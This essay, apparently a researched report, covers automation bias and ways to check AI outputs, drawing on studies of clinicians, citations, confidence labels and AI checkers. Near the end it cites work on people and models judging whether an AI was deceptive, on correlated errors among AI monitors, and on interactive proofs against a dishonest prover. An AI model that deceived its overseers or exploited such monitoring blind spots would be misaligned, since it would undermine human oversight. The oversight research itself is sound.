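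A developer therefore can't assume that users will catch an error just because they easily could. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of answers and a quick look-up finds 90% of those errors. If every user checks, uncaught errors remain in 0.5% of answers. If only 41% of users check, which was the share of people in the browser study who opened an ordinary website for every question, uncaught errors remain in about 3.2%. A perfect look-up would lower this only to about 3%, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from getting more people to check.

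## Automation bias among trained professionals

The lawyers who filed invented cases were qualified to check them, so training doesn't prevent every such mistake. Court records can't show how much training helps, because nobody counts the lawyers who caught an invented case before filing. Experiments on pilots, doctors and medical students are better evidence, because the researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it.

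### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, an automated checklist recommended that pilots facing an engine fire shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The usual definition of automation bias, quoted earlier, comes from a 1996 chapter by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka.

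Doctors had the same problem long before chatbots, with machines that print a diagnosis beside a patient's heartbeat trace. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of traces that these machines had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

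Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review named workload, time pressure and task complexity as conditions that affect automation bias. According to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, clinicians rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with a system can also make them doubt their instincts.

Goddard and colleagues later asked family doctors to prescribe for 20 invented patients, showed them simulated advice that was sometimes wrong, and let them revise their prescriptions. The advice improved accuracy in 13.1% of cases, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), but some doctors changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one.

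### Busy people and hard checks

For years, most researchers thought people overlooked a machine's mistakes because they were doing too many things at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this view, a doctor with a single case and no distractions should be fairly safe from complacency.

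Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people doing a single task. From 890 papers, they selected 40 in which participants could have done the task by hand and could have checked whether the automation was right. Only six came from health care. Lyell and Coiera then rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how hard it is to check that the automation is working correctly. The single tasks that showed automation bias typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high verification complexity.

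An operator can check an automatic alarm at a glance if the gauge has the danger zone marked in red. If the display shows only numbers, the operator has to remember the safe range for each one, so the same check takes more thought. Checking a suggested diagnosis is hard even for a doctor with no other tasks, because the doctor has to weigh the symptoms, the history and the other diseases that could explain them.

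This evidence shows an association but doesn't establish a cause, because tasks that are hard to check also tend to be hard to do. In addition, few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with people working without automation.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) did include such a comparison. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient, and the students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest.

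For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the system's built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
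|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

With incorrect alerts, students caught fewer than half as many dangerous medicines as they did with no alerts at all.

Task complexity made no difference, contrary to what Lyell and Coiera's review would suggest. Students given incorrect alerts missed 79% of the dangerous medicines on lists of three and 75% on lists of eight. Interrupting them with a dose calculation had no clear effect either. The longer lists may have been a weak test of complexity, because students without alerts also did about equally well on both lengths. A longer list requires more look-ups, but it may not make each look-up harder.

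The problem is probably smaller in hospitals than in the experiment. The software was wrong for half of the patients for whom it was switched on, the students had little experience of prescribing, and no real patient could be harmed.

The system also logged what the students read. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed these logs for the uninterrupted tasks. When students opened the drug reference at all, they spent 34% of their time reading it if they had no alerts, 27% if the alerts were incorrect and 18% if the alerts were correct. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when there was no software. Those who didn't look it up were more likely to prescribe it.

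The researchers think skipping the reference very likely caused the errors, but the logs can't prove it, because careful students may read more and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. Among students who looked up a safe medicine that the software had wrongly flagged, 45.9% still left it out, even though the reference contradicted the alert. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A hospital that records which sources its doctors open can therefore identify those who skipped a check, but it can't tell whether the others checked properly.

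### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Qualified specialists also follow wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

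| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists then gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Their 45.5% accuracy is a rough figure because there were only five of them.

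The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a much higher error rate than that of the systems hospitals use. The table also compares the radiologists' accuracy after right suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones, not with their accuracy when reading unaided. Right suggestions may have raised their accuracy above its usual level, in which case the gap overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

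*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't show how often readers miss cancers in practice. They do suggest that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can mislead experts as much as a false alarm.

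Professionals may follow wrong advice from a human expert about as readily as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under either label.

### Physicians advised by language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which might make mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group's suggestions were free of errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

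About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given flawed advice on three of the six cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, according to Patel's newsletter AI-Rx. That group was also 18.3 percentage points less likely to name the right diagnosis first. The average scores include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points.

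The trial found a large effect even after 20 hours of training. Patel treats this as a sign that education can't solve the problem, but the trial doesn't show that. Every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

Agreement with a wrong AI can also be a coincidence, since doctors sometimes reach the same wrong diagnosis on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were all hard to diagnose. In about half the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran without the doctor seeing it.

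When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. On these estimates, about two-thirds of the agreement would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a difference as large as 37 points.

The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The unassisted doctors had no access to reference books or websites, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a normal surgery. At least one author was affiliated with the assistant's maker.

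*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) is a wider review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and 2025. It identifies professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the demands of checking as factors that interact to produce automation bias. It concludes that explanations alone often fail to prevent the bias, and that getting users to check for themselves is the most promising remedy. But checking may not be enough, since nearly half of the student prescribers who looked up the falsely flagged medicine still got it wrong.

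### When flawed assistance still helps

People can catch fewer of a system's errors and still make fewer errors in total, because right advice prevents mistakes they would have made alone. Whether this happens depends on four quantities:

- *u* is how often the professional is right without AI.
- *r* is how often they are right when the AI's advice is right.
- *w* is how often they are right when its advice is wrong.
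- *e* is the share of cases in which its advice is wrong.

With AI, the professional is right in (1 − *e*)*r* + *ew* of all cases. This is better than working alone if

*e* < (*r* − *u*)/(*r* − *w*).

The prescribing experiment gives three of these quantities. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines without alerts, 91.7% with correct alerts and 22.2% with incorrect ones. The threshold is therefore (91.7 − 50.9)/(91.7 − 22.2), or about 59%. Alerts would reduce the number of dangerous medicines prescribed unless they were wrong for more than about 59% of patients.

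That calculation does not include the safe medicines that students left out because of false alerts. If both kinds of error count equally, the threshold falls to about 33%. The table applies the students' results to software with different error rates, assuming that every failure includes both a missed danger and a false alert, as in the experiment.

| Share of patients for whom the alerts are wrong | Dangerous medicines prescribed, per 100 patients | Both kinds of error, per 100 patients |
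|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49 | 56 |
| 10% | 15 | 26 |
| 30% | 29 | 52 |
| 50% | 43 | 78 |
| 70% | 57 | 104 |

At the experiment's error rate of 50%, the software prevented some dangerous prescriptions but increased the total number of errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. Prescribing a potentially lethal drug is worse than omitting a painkiller, but patients can also suffer when they don't get a medicine they need.

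Lyell and colleagues point out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, but the calculation assumes that people respond to wrong advice in the same way however rare it is. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and students become so trusting that they catch none of the dangers it misses. They would prescribe about 10 dangerous medicines per 100 patients, down from 15. A large enough improvement in the AI can therefore make up for a complete loss of vigilance, though all the remaining errors would reach patients.

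Experts are better at resisting wrong advice, but they also have less to gain from right advice. Dratsch and colleagues' figures don't include unaided accuracy, so suppose that it is 60% for inexperienced radiologists and 78% for very experienced ones. With an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, the inexperienced group's accuracy would rise to about 68%, while the very experienced group's would fall to about 75%.

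Cusacovich and colleagues similarly found that doctors who did worst without the assistant gained about 35 percentage points from it, while those who did best gained nothing measurable. Part of this difference is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers ranked doctors by their unassisted results. A doctor who had been unlucky in the unassisted cases would appear to improve with the assistant even if it had no effect.

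### Net effects in real care

The strongest evidence that AI can help despite automation bias comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. Some readers may have missed cancers because the AI did, but any such losses were smaller than the gains.

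Correct advice helps only if people accept it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by following GPT-4 more often, so underreliance may have hurt their performance more than overreliance did.

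Sánchez suggests that the difference between screening and diagnosis may come from how easily doctors can check the advice. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. It also applies only to what the AI marks, because a radiologist has to search the rest of the image to find a cancer the AI missed.

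Regular use of AI may also change how well professionals work without it. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop. If the doctors did become less vigilant, the AI would look more helpful in later comparisons partly because their unassisted work had got worse.

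Applying the formula also requires knowing how often the AI is wrong, which a doctor may be unable to find out. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The student prescribers would have done worse with software that missed two-thirds of the dangerous medicines than with no software. Doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, so even an expert who checked each one carefully couldn't have measured how many cases the system missed.

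## Tools and designs that make checking cheaper

Developers often add an explanation, a list of sources or a confidence score to an AI's answer, hoping that users will catch more of its mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person check the answer. A highlighted route through a maze, as in the experiments described earlier, lets the person do this, but a list of influential features doesn't. If a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and reports that age and earlier arrests counted most, the judge learns what went into the prediction but not whether it is right.

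A highlighted passage can be enough to check one answer but not another. If an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the user only has to read that sentence. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the user has to read all of it to check the classification.

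Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It occurred in all five tests with checkable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

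The pattern is very neat, partly because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. Two studies gave people written arguments to help them answer questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classify the arguments in the unsuccessful study as uncheckable and the interactive arguments in the successful one as checkable. Someone else might have classified them differently.

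Some explanations allow only a partial check. If a route through a maze crosses a wall, the user can see that the route is wrong, but this doesn't show that the maze has no way out. Similarly, a valid route to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, though in a maze with loops the user would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

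In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested a display that let people compare options in this way. They had 131 students choose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Students judged the advice faster and more accurately when the screen showed how conditions would affect both plans. The fuller display added several kinds of information, so the comparison may not be the only reason it worked.

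### Easy and hard decisions

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested highlighted words, a common form of feature list. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words had influenced it most. The AI got 14 of the biographies wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard each one was by how much people disagreed about it without AI.

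People accepted more wrong suggestions as the decisions got harder. Highlighting reduced this for easy biographies, but it helped less as difficulty rose and not at all for the hardest ones. This pattern was barely statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI, and it could be due to chance for how often they chose the right profession.

The maze experiments seem to show the opposite, since explanations helped most with the largest mazes, but mazes and biographies are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes effort to solve, and a reader can spot a mistake in a proposed route without solving the maze. A biography is hard when it fits two professions, and highlighting "university" and "patients" doesn't help a reader decide between professor and physician. Highlighting may still suit people who supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in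 content moderation.

### Linked sources and quoted passages

A user can confirm a factual claim by opening a linked source, if the source supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (*Cited but Not Verified*, 2026) had 14 models write research reports using web search, then had an AI judge compare each cited claim with its source. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 steps to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

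These figures may be too harsh, because the method treated a citation as covering every uncited sentence before it in the passage and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was unsure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. All of these tests predate the current models.

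Few people open the links cited in AI search summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked a cited source on about 1% of visits to those pages. The study counted only the first three sources in each summary, and many searches are too trivial to be worth checking.

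People open few links even when their task is to check answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over references more than they clicked them, and hovering often opens a preview. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

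Citation previews may be more useful if they include the evidence itself. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) points out that readers can rarely tell from a citation number what evidence the source contains, and proposes a design that shows an excerpt first and more detail on request. Chatbot users interviewed by Warren, Eser and colleagues for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) preferred quoted passages to bare links, because the passages took less effort to check. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

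A program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page. Checking that the quotation is fair is harder, because the next paragraph may contain an exception. Someone who reads only the excerpt would miss it, like the tenant whose lease summary left out a clause.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence score is meant to help users see which answers need checking, but people interpret it in different ways. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took "85% confidence" to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

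Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot exchange each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Confidence and source labels had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether the labels led anyone to check.

Tatasciore and colleagues measured students' decisions. For about half the students, the system marked each piece of advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this did not improve overall accuracy. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. The paper describes a similar result from an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. A confidence display made the pilots less prone to automation bias, but a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence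 advice, including correct advice. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer had the same drawback in a study that Warren and colleagues cite.

Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and the AI highlights 20 claims as uncertain, including 7 of the wrong ones. A user who looks up all 20 finds 7 errors by checking a fifth of the claims. If the user can't look them up and discards them instead, they also lose 13 correct claims. In both cases, 3 errors remain among the 80 claims that weren't highlighted and so looked safe.

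### Answering first

Some designs make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Fok and Weld note that it also slows decisions, takes more effort and leaves users less satisfied.

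Writing down their own answer first doesn't always protect people from bad advice, as the family doctors who abandoned correct prescriptions showed. The user also has to know something about the question, as a radiologist does when recording an independent reading of a scan. The host could only have guessed at the title of the guest's thesis.

Fok and Weld describe another way to keep people thinking, in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. The user then can't just copy a recommendation, although the AI still chooses which evidence to present.

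### Splitting a claim into small checks

A long answer may be easier to check in pieces. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyse this idea using interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a weak checker questions a powerful and possibly dishonest prover. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organizer lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once, and checks requirements drawn at random. The AI can't convince the organizer that a real clash isn't there, because the organizer compares its answers with fixed records.

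Checking requirements at random can take more work than checking them all. If one of 100 requirements fails, each random draw has a 1% chance of finding it, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 draws. Going through the list once takes only 100 checks. Random draws are more useful when errors are widespread. If a tenth of the requirements failed, 29 draws would give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, however long the list.

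Random tests are useful when a single error anywhere is likely to make the test fail. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) takes a lot of arithmetic, but a much shorter random test catches a wrong result at least half the time. A wrong result has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such tests.

That assumes the checker never makes mistakes, but the analysis by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allows for human error. The table applies their formulas to the matrix test for a reviewer who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong result, assuming the AI always supplies what the reviewer asks for.

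| Checks the reviewer carries out correctly | Tests needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a right result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

Each extra check helps catch wrong results but gives the reviewer another chance to wrongly reject a correct one. Splitting the work into small checks therefore helps only if they are easy enough that reviewers almost never make mistakes. Nobody has measured how reliably people would do these checks. The paper's simulations used a second language model instead of a person.

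The closest evidence from humans comes from 2020 experiments, cited by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Three products redesigned for checking

Husain, a consultant, sketches new designs for three products in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (2026) to show how developers might apply these ideas, but doesn't report whether users caught more errors with the new designs.

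The first product answers business questions such as "What was net revenue last quarter?" The original design returned only a number. The new one adds the definition of net revenue, the database query and a list of what the AI couldn't confirm. In Husain's sketch, that list includes a figure for returned goods, which is only an estimate because the data haven't arrived yet.

The second tool writes lesson plans for physical education teachers. The redesigned version starts with a plan that other schools already use, rather than from scratch, and marks its changes. A teacher can then review only the edits, such as a shorter warm-up, instead of the whole lesson. This works only if the original plan was good and suits the new class.

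The third drafted medical reports of fifty pages or more for injured workers' compensation claims. Checking one could take a doctor as long as writing it. Husain advised the founder to have the AI extract facts from the patient's records, link each to its page and point out contradictions. The doctor would review these findings before the software assembled a report. The links won't help the doctor find facts that the AI failed to extract.

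### AI systems as checkers

When people don't have time to check, a developer can have another AI do it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested this on references in scientific papers, using 2,526 entries with 14 kinds of error, from invented papers to swapped authors. The table applies their results to a list of 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty, about the rate they consider realistic for a conference.

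| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 20) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 19 | 468 |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 |

Most flags are false alarms, even with the best checker, so a conference that rejected papers because of a flag would mostly punish honest authors. An author can resolve a false alarm in a minute or two, and someone who looked up only the 176 items Claude flagged would find 18 of the 20 faults with less than a fifth of the work of looking up everything.

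Database look-ups added false alarms because no database lists every paper, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Models were also more likely to wrongly flag papers published after their training. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025.

The combination in the last row avoids much of this because a conventional program compares each reference with several databases and passes only the unclear cases to the language model. Kim and colleagues built the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit. All these checkers test only whether a reference's details are right, not whether the cited paper supports the claim.

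### Shared mistakes

An AI can also help a person to check, but the person may then repeat its mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people answered each question, and the study used their most common answer. Some people had no help. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short argument, or worked through smaller questions that Google's Gemini had often already answered.

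| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where that AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | – |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

People with help caught far fewer of the AI's errors, and catching those errors is a reviewer's job. Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better where the AI was right, by 7 points with Sonnet's help and 12 with Gemini's. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and listed the right one below it, people rarely picked the right one. On the questions about deception, they picked it in only 11% of the cases where they chose a listed answer. Shi and colleagues treat the comparison as observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the drop in errors caught.

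Replacing the person with a second AI doesn't solve the problem if the two models fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincided, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (both always fail together). They found 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 for a model and people without help. Hard questions probably explain some of this overlap, since both people and models tend to get them wrong.

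Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, only about 1.2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.41, the share would be about 5%, and at 0.60 it would be about 7%. At the higher correlation, a user who assumed the errors were unrelated would underestimate the risk almost sixfold. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite research showing that model judges are also biased by an answer's length and position, and towards answers they wrote themselves.

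A second checker is much more useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of Shi and colleagues' questions correctly, but at least one of Sonnet and the unassisted people was right on 78%. It is hard to know which to believe when they disagree. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing, most of them based on confidence, and on average even the best did slightly worse than always using the more accurate of the two.

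Hiding the AI's verdict from the person may help. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without its conclusion. Developers can also choose a checker that uses different evidence, as the reference-checking program does. For the host's toast, a tool that searches the university catalogue would be a better check than a second chatbot, which may have been trained on the same web pages as the first. The tool would wrongly flag a real thesis if the catalogue didn't list it, but the host could then ask the guest.

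## Should release depend on whether users can check?

Even the best checking tools leave some errors beyond the user's reach. A developer then has to decide whether to offer the AI for that task at all. The case for basing this decision on whether users can check the results goes like this:

1. The AI makes mistakes on the task often enough to matter.
2. Its developer can't remove all of those mistakes before release.
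3. Where a check is cheap, users catch enough of the mistakes.
4. Where a check isn't feasible, mistakes reach someone.
5. So a task that users can't feasibly check needs some other safeguard before release.

A check is feasible if users can make it before they act, with the time, skill and access they have. If users can't check an output, an expert's review or good evidence that errors are rare could serve as the safeguard instead, so the argument doesn't call for a ban on all such outputs.

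### Do the premises hold?

Whether mistakes are frequent enough to matter depends on the task, and for questions about voting they clearly are. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting incomplete or outdated. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI products before the US midterm elections. Accuracy varied substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. A voter who relies on an old registration deadline may be unable to vote, even if they learn the right date after it has passed.

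In Ahuja's tests, AI tools copied fixed items from fund documents with 100% accuracy but reconciled accounts correctly only 79.9% of the time. The documents for both tasks were artificial and tidier than real ones. The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm each error does. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a much stricter standard than cake recipes need.

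Developers almost certainly can't remove every mistake, since nobody can test every question that people will ask. But this is a weak argument against release, because people use cars, medicines and human advisers despite their faults. The decision should depend on what happens to the mistakes that remain.

The weakest premise is that users catch enough mistakes when checking takes little effort. The browser study showed that many people skip a check that takes one click. People can also approve an output without checking it, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a code change that is easy to approve can look much like a verified one. A developer therefore needs to know what share of errors users catch, not just whether they could catch them.

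Mistakes that nobody can check for reach someone almost by definition, but they don't always do harm. A clumsy line in a translated poem does its readers very little harm. A better version of the argument would therefore be that another safeguard is needed wherever uncaught mistakes are likely to do serious harm, including on tasks that users could check but don't.

### When reliability can replace checking

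Evidence that an AI is reliable has to count as a safeguard. If an AI made mistakes as rarely as a calculator does, it would make no sense to hold it back because users couldn't check its outputs. People don't redo a calculator's sums by hand, and a law requiring them to would waste their time.

But that trust in calculators rests on one narrow kind of task, where the same keys always give the same result. An AI's good record on one task is weak evidence about another. One of the models Ahuja tested scored 92.7% across all the financial tasks but only 31.9% on reconciling accounts. When asked whether an account balanced, it did about as well as guessing, so a single demonstration could easily have gone well. Of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 got everything right in one run on one case, but only 32 met Ahuja's stricter standard, which included at least 99% accuracy over all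 cases and repeated runs, and the same output each time. That standard reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and a different standard would give a different number.

Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents the same instructions in several phrasings, and some models did noticeably worse on the rewordings. A customer-service agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan". A developer who tested only the first phrasing would overestimate the agent's reliability.

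Rabanser and colleagues argue that the less a person supervises an AI, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but it would be unacceptable for issuing refunds that nobody reviews. They suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into real use. They also warn that developers can tune an agent to score well, and that a good score could become an excuse for releasing it too early.

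A developer who relies on the model's reliability instead of on users' checks therefore has to audit hundreds of outputs or more for each task, based on the earlier calculation, and repeat the audit when the model changes.

### What people would do without the AI

An unchecked answer can be worse than an expert's and still be better than nothing. Suppose a right answer does *b* units of good compared with no answer, a wrong one does *h* units of harm, and the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Offering it unchecked is then better than offering nothing if (1 − *e*)*b* is greater than *eh*, which means that

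*e* < *b*/(*b* + *h*).

In the Seattle study of hospital discharge instructions, 7% of the machine-translated Spanish sections had an error that could affect care. At that rate, unchecked translation is better than none as long as a wrong section does less than about 13 times as much harm as a right one does good. In Somali, 92% of sections had such an error, so a right section would have to do at least 11.5 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

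The formula assumes that users would otherwise have no help, which is sometimes false. A voter who wants to know a registration deadline can usually find it on an election office's website for free. A chatbot that links to that page does more good than one that answers from memory, even if its answers are usually right.

People who can't afford experts often have no alternative to a chatbot. If it refuses to explain a legal letter, they may get no explanation at all, whereas someone with a lawyer is only delayed by a few minutes. A seemingly cautious rule against releasing outputs that users can't check could therefore mostly hurt people who already have the least help.

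This is a serious objection to refusing by default, but it doesn't show that unchecked release is safe for these people. Oyemike and colleagues point out that gaps in training data make AI less dependable in some settings. They also cite a worldwide survey in which people in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to worry about AI's accuracy. People with the least access to experts may therefore get the least reliable answers and also find them hardest to check. Error rates measured in English are almost no guide to accuracy in a language such as Somali, so developers can measure them in these users' own languages and pay for reviewers where the rates are too high.

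### Skipped checks and other people's risks

Treating checkable tasks differently may make sense even if people skip easy checks, because software can make some of those checks for them. It can run a program's tests or look up a name in a register before showing the result, and withhold the result if the check fails. This works only for properties that software can test, and it leaves less to the user's judgment.

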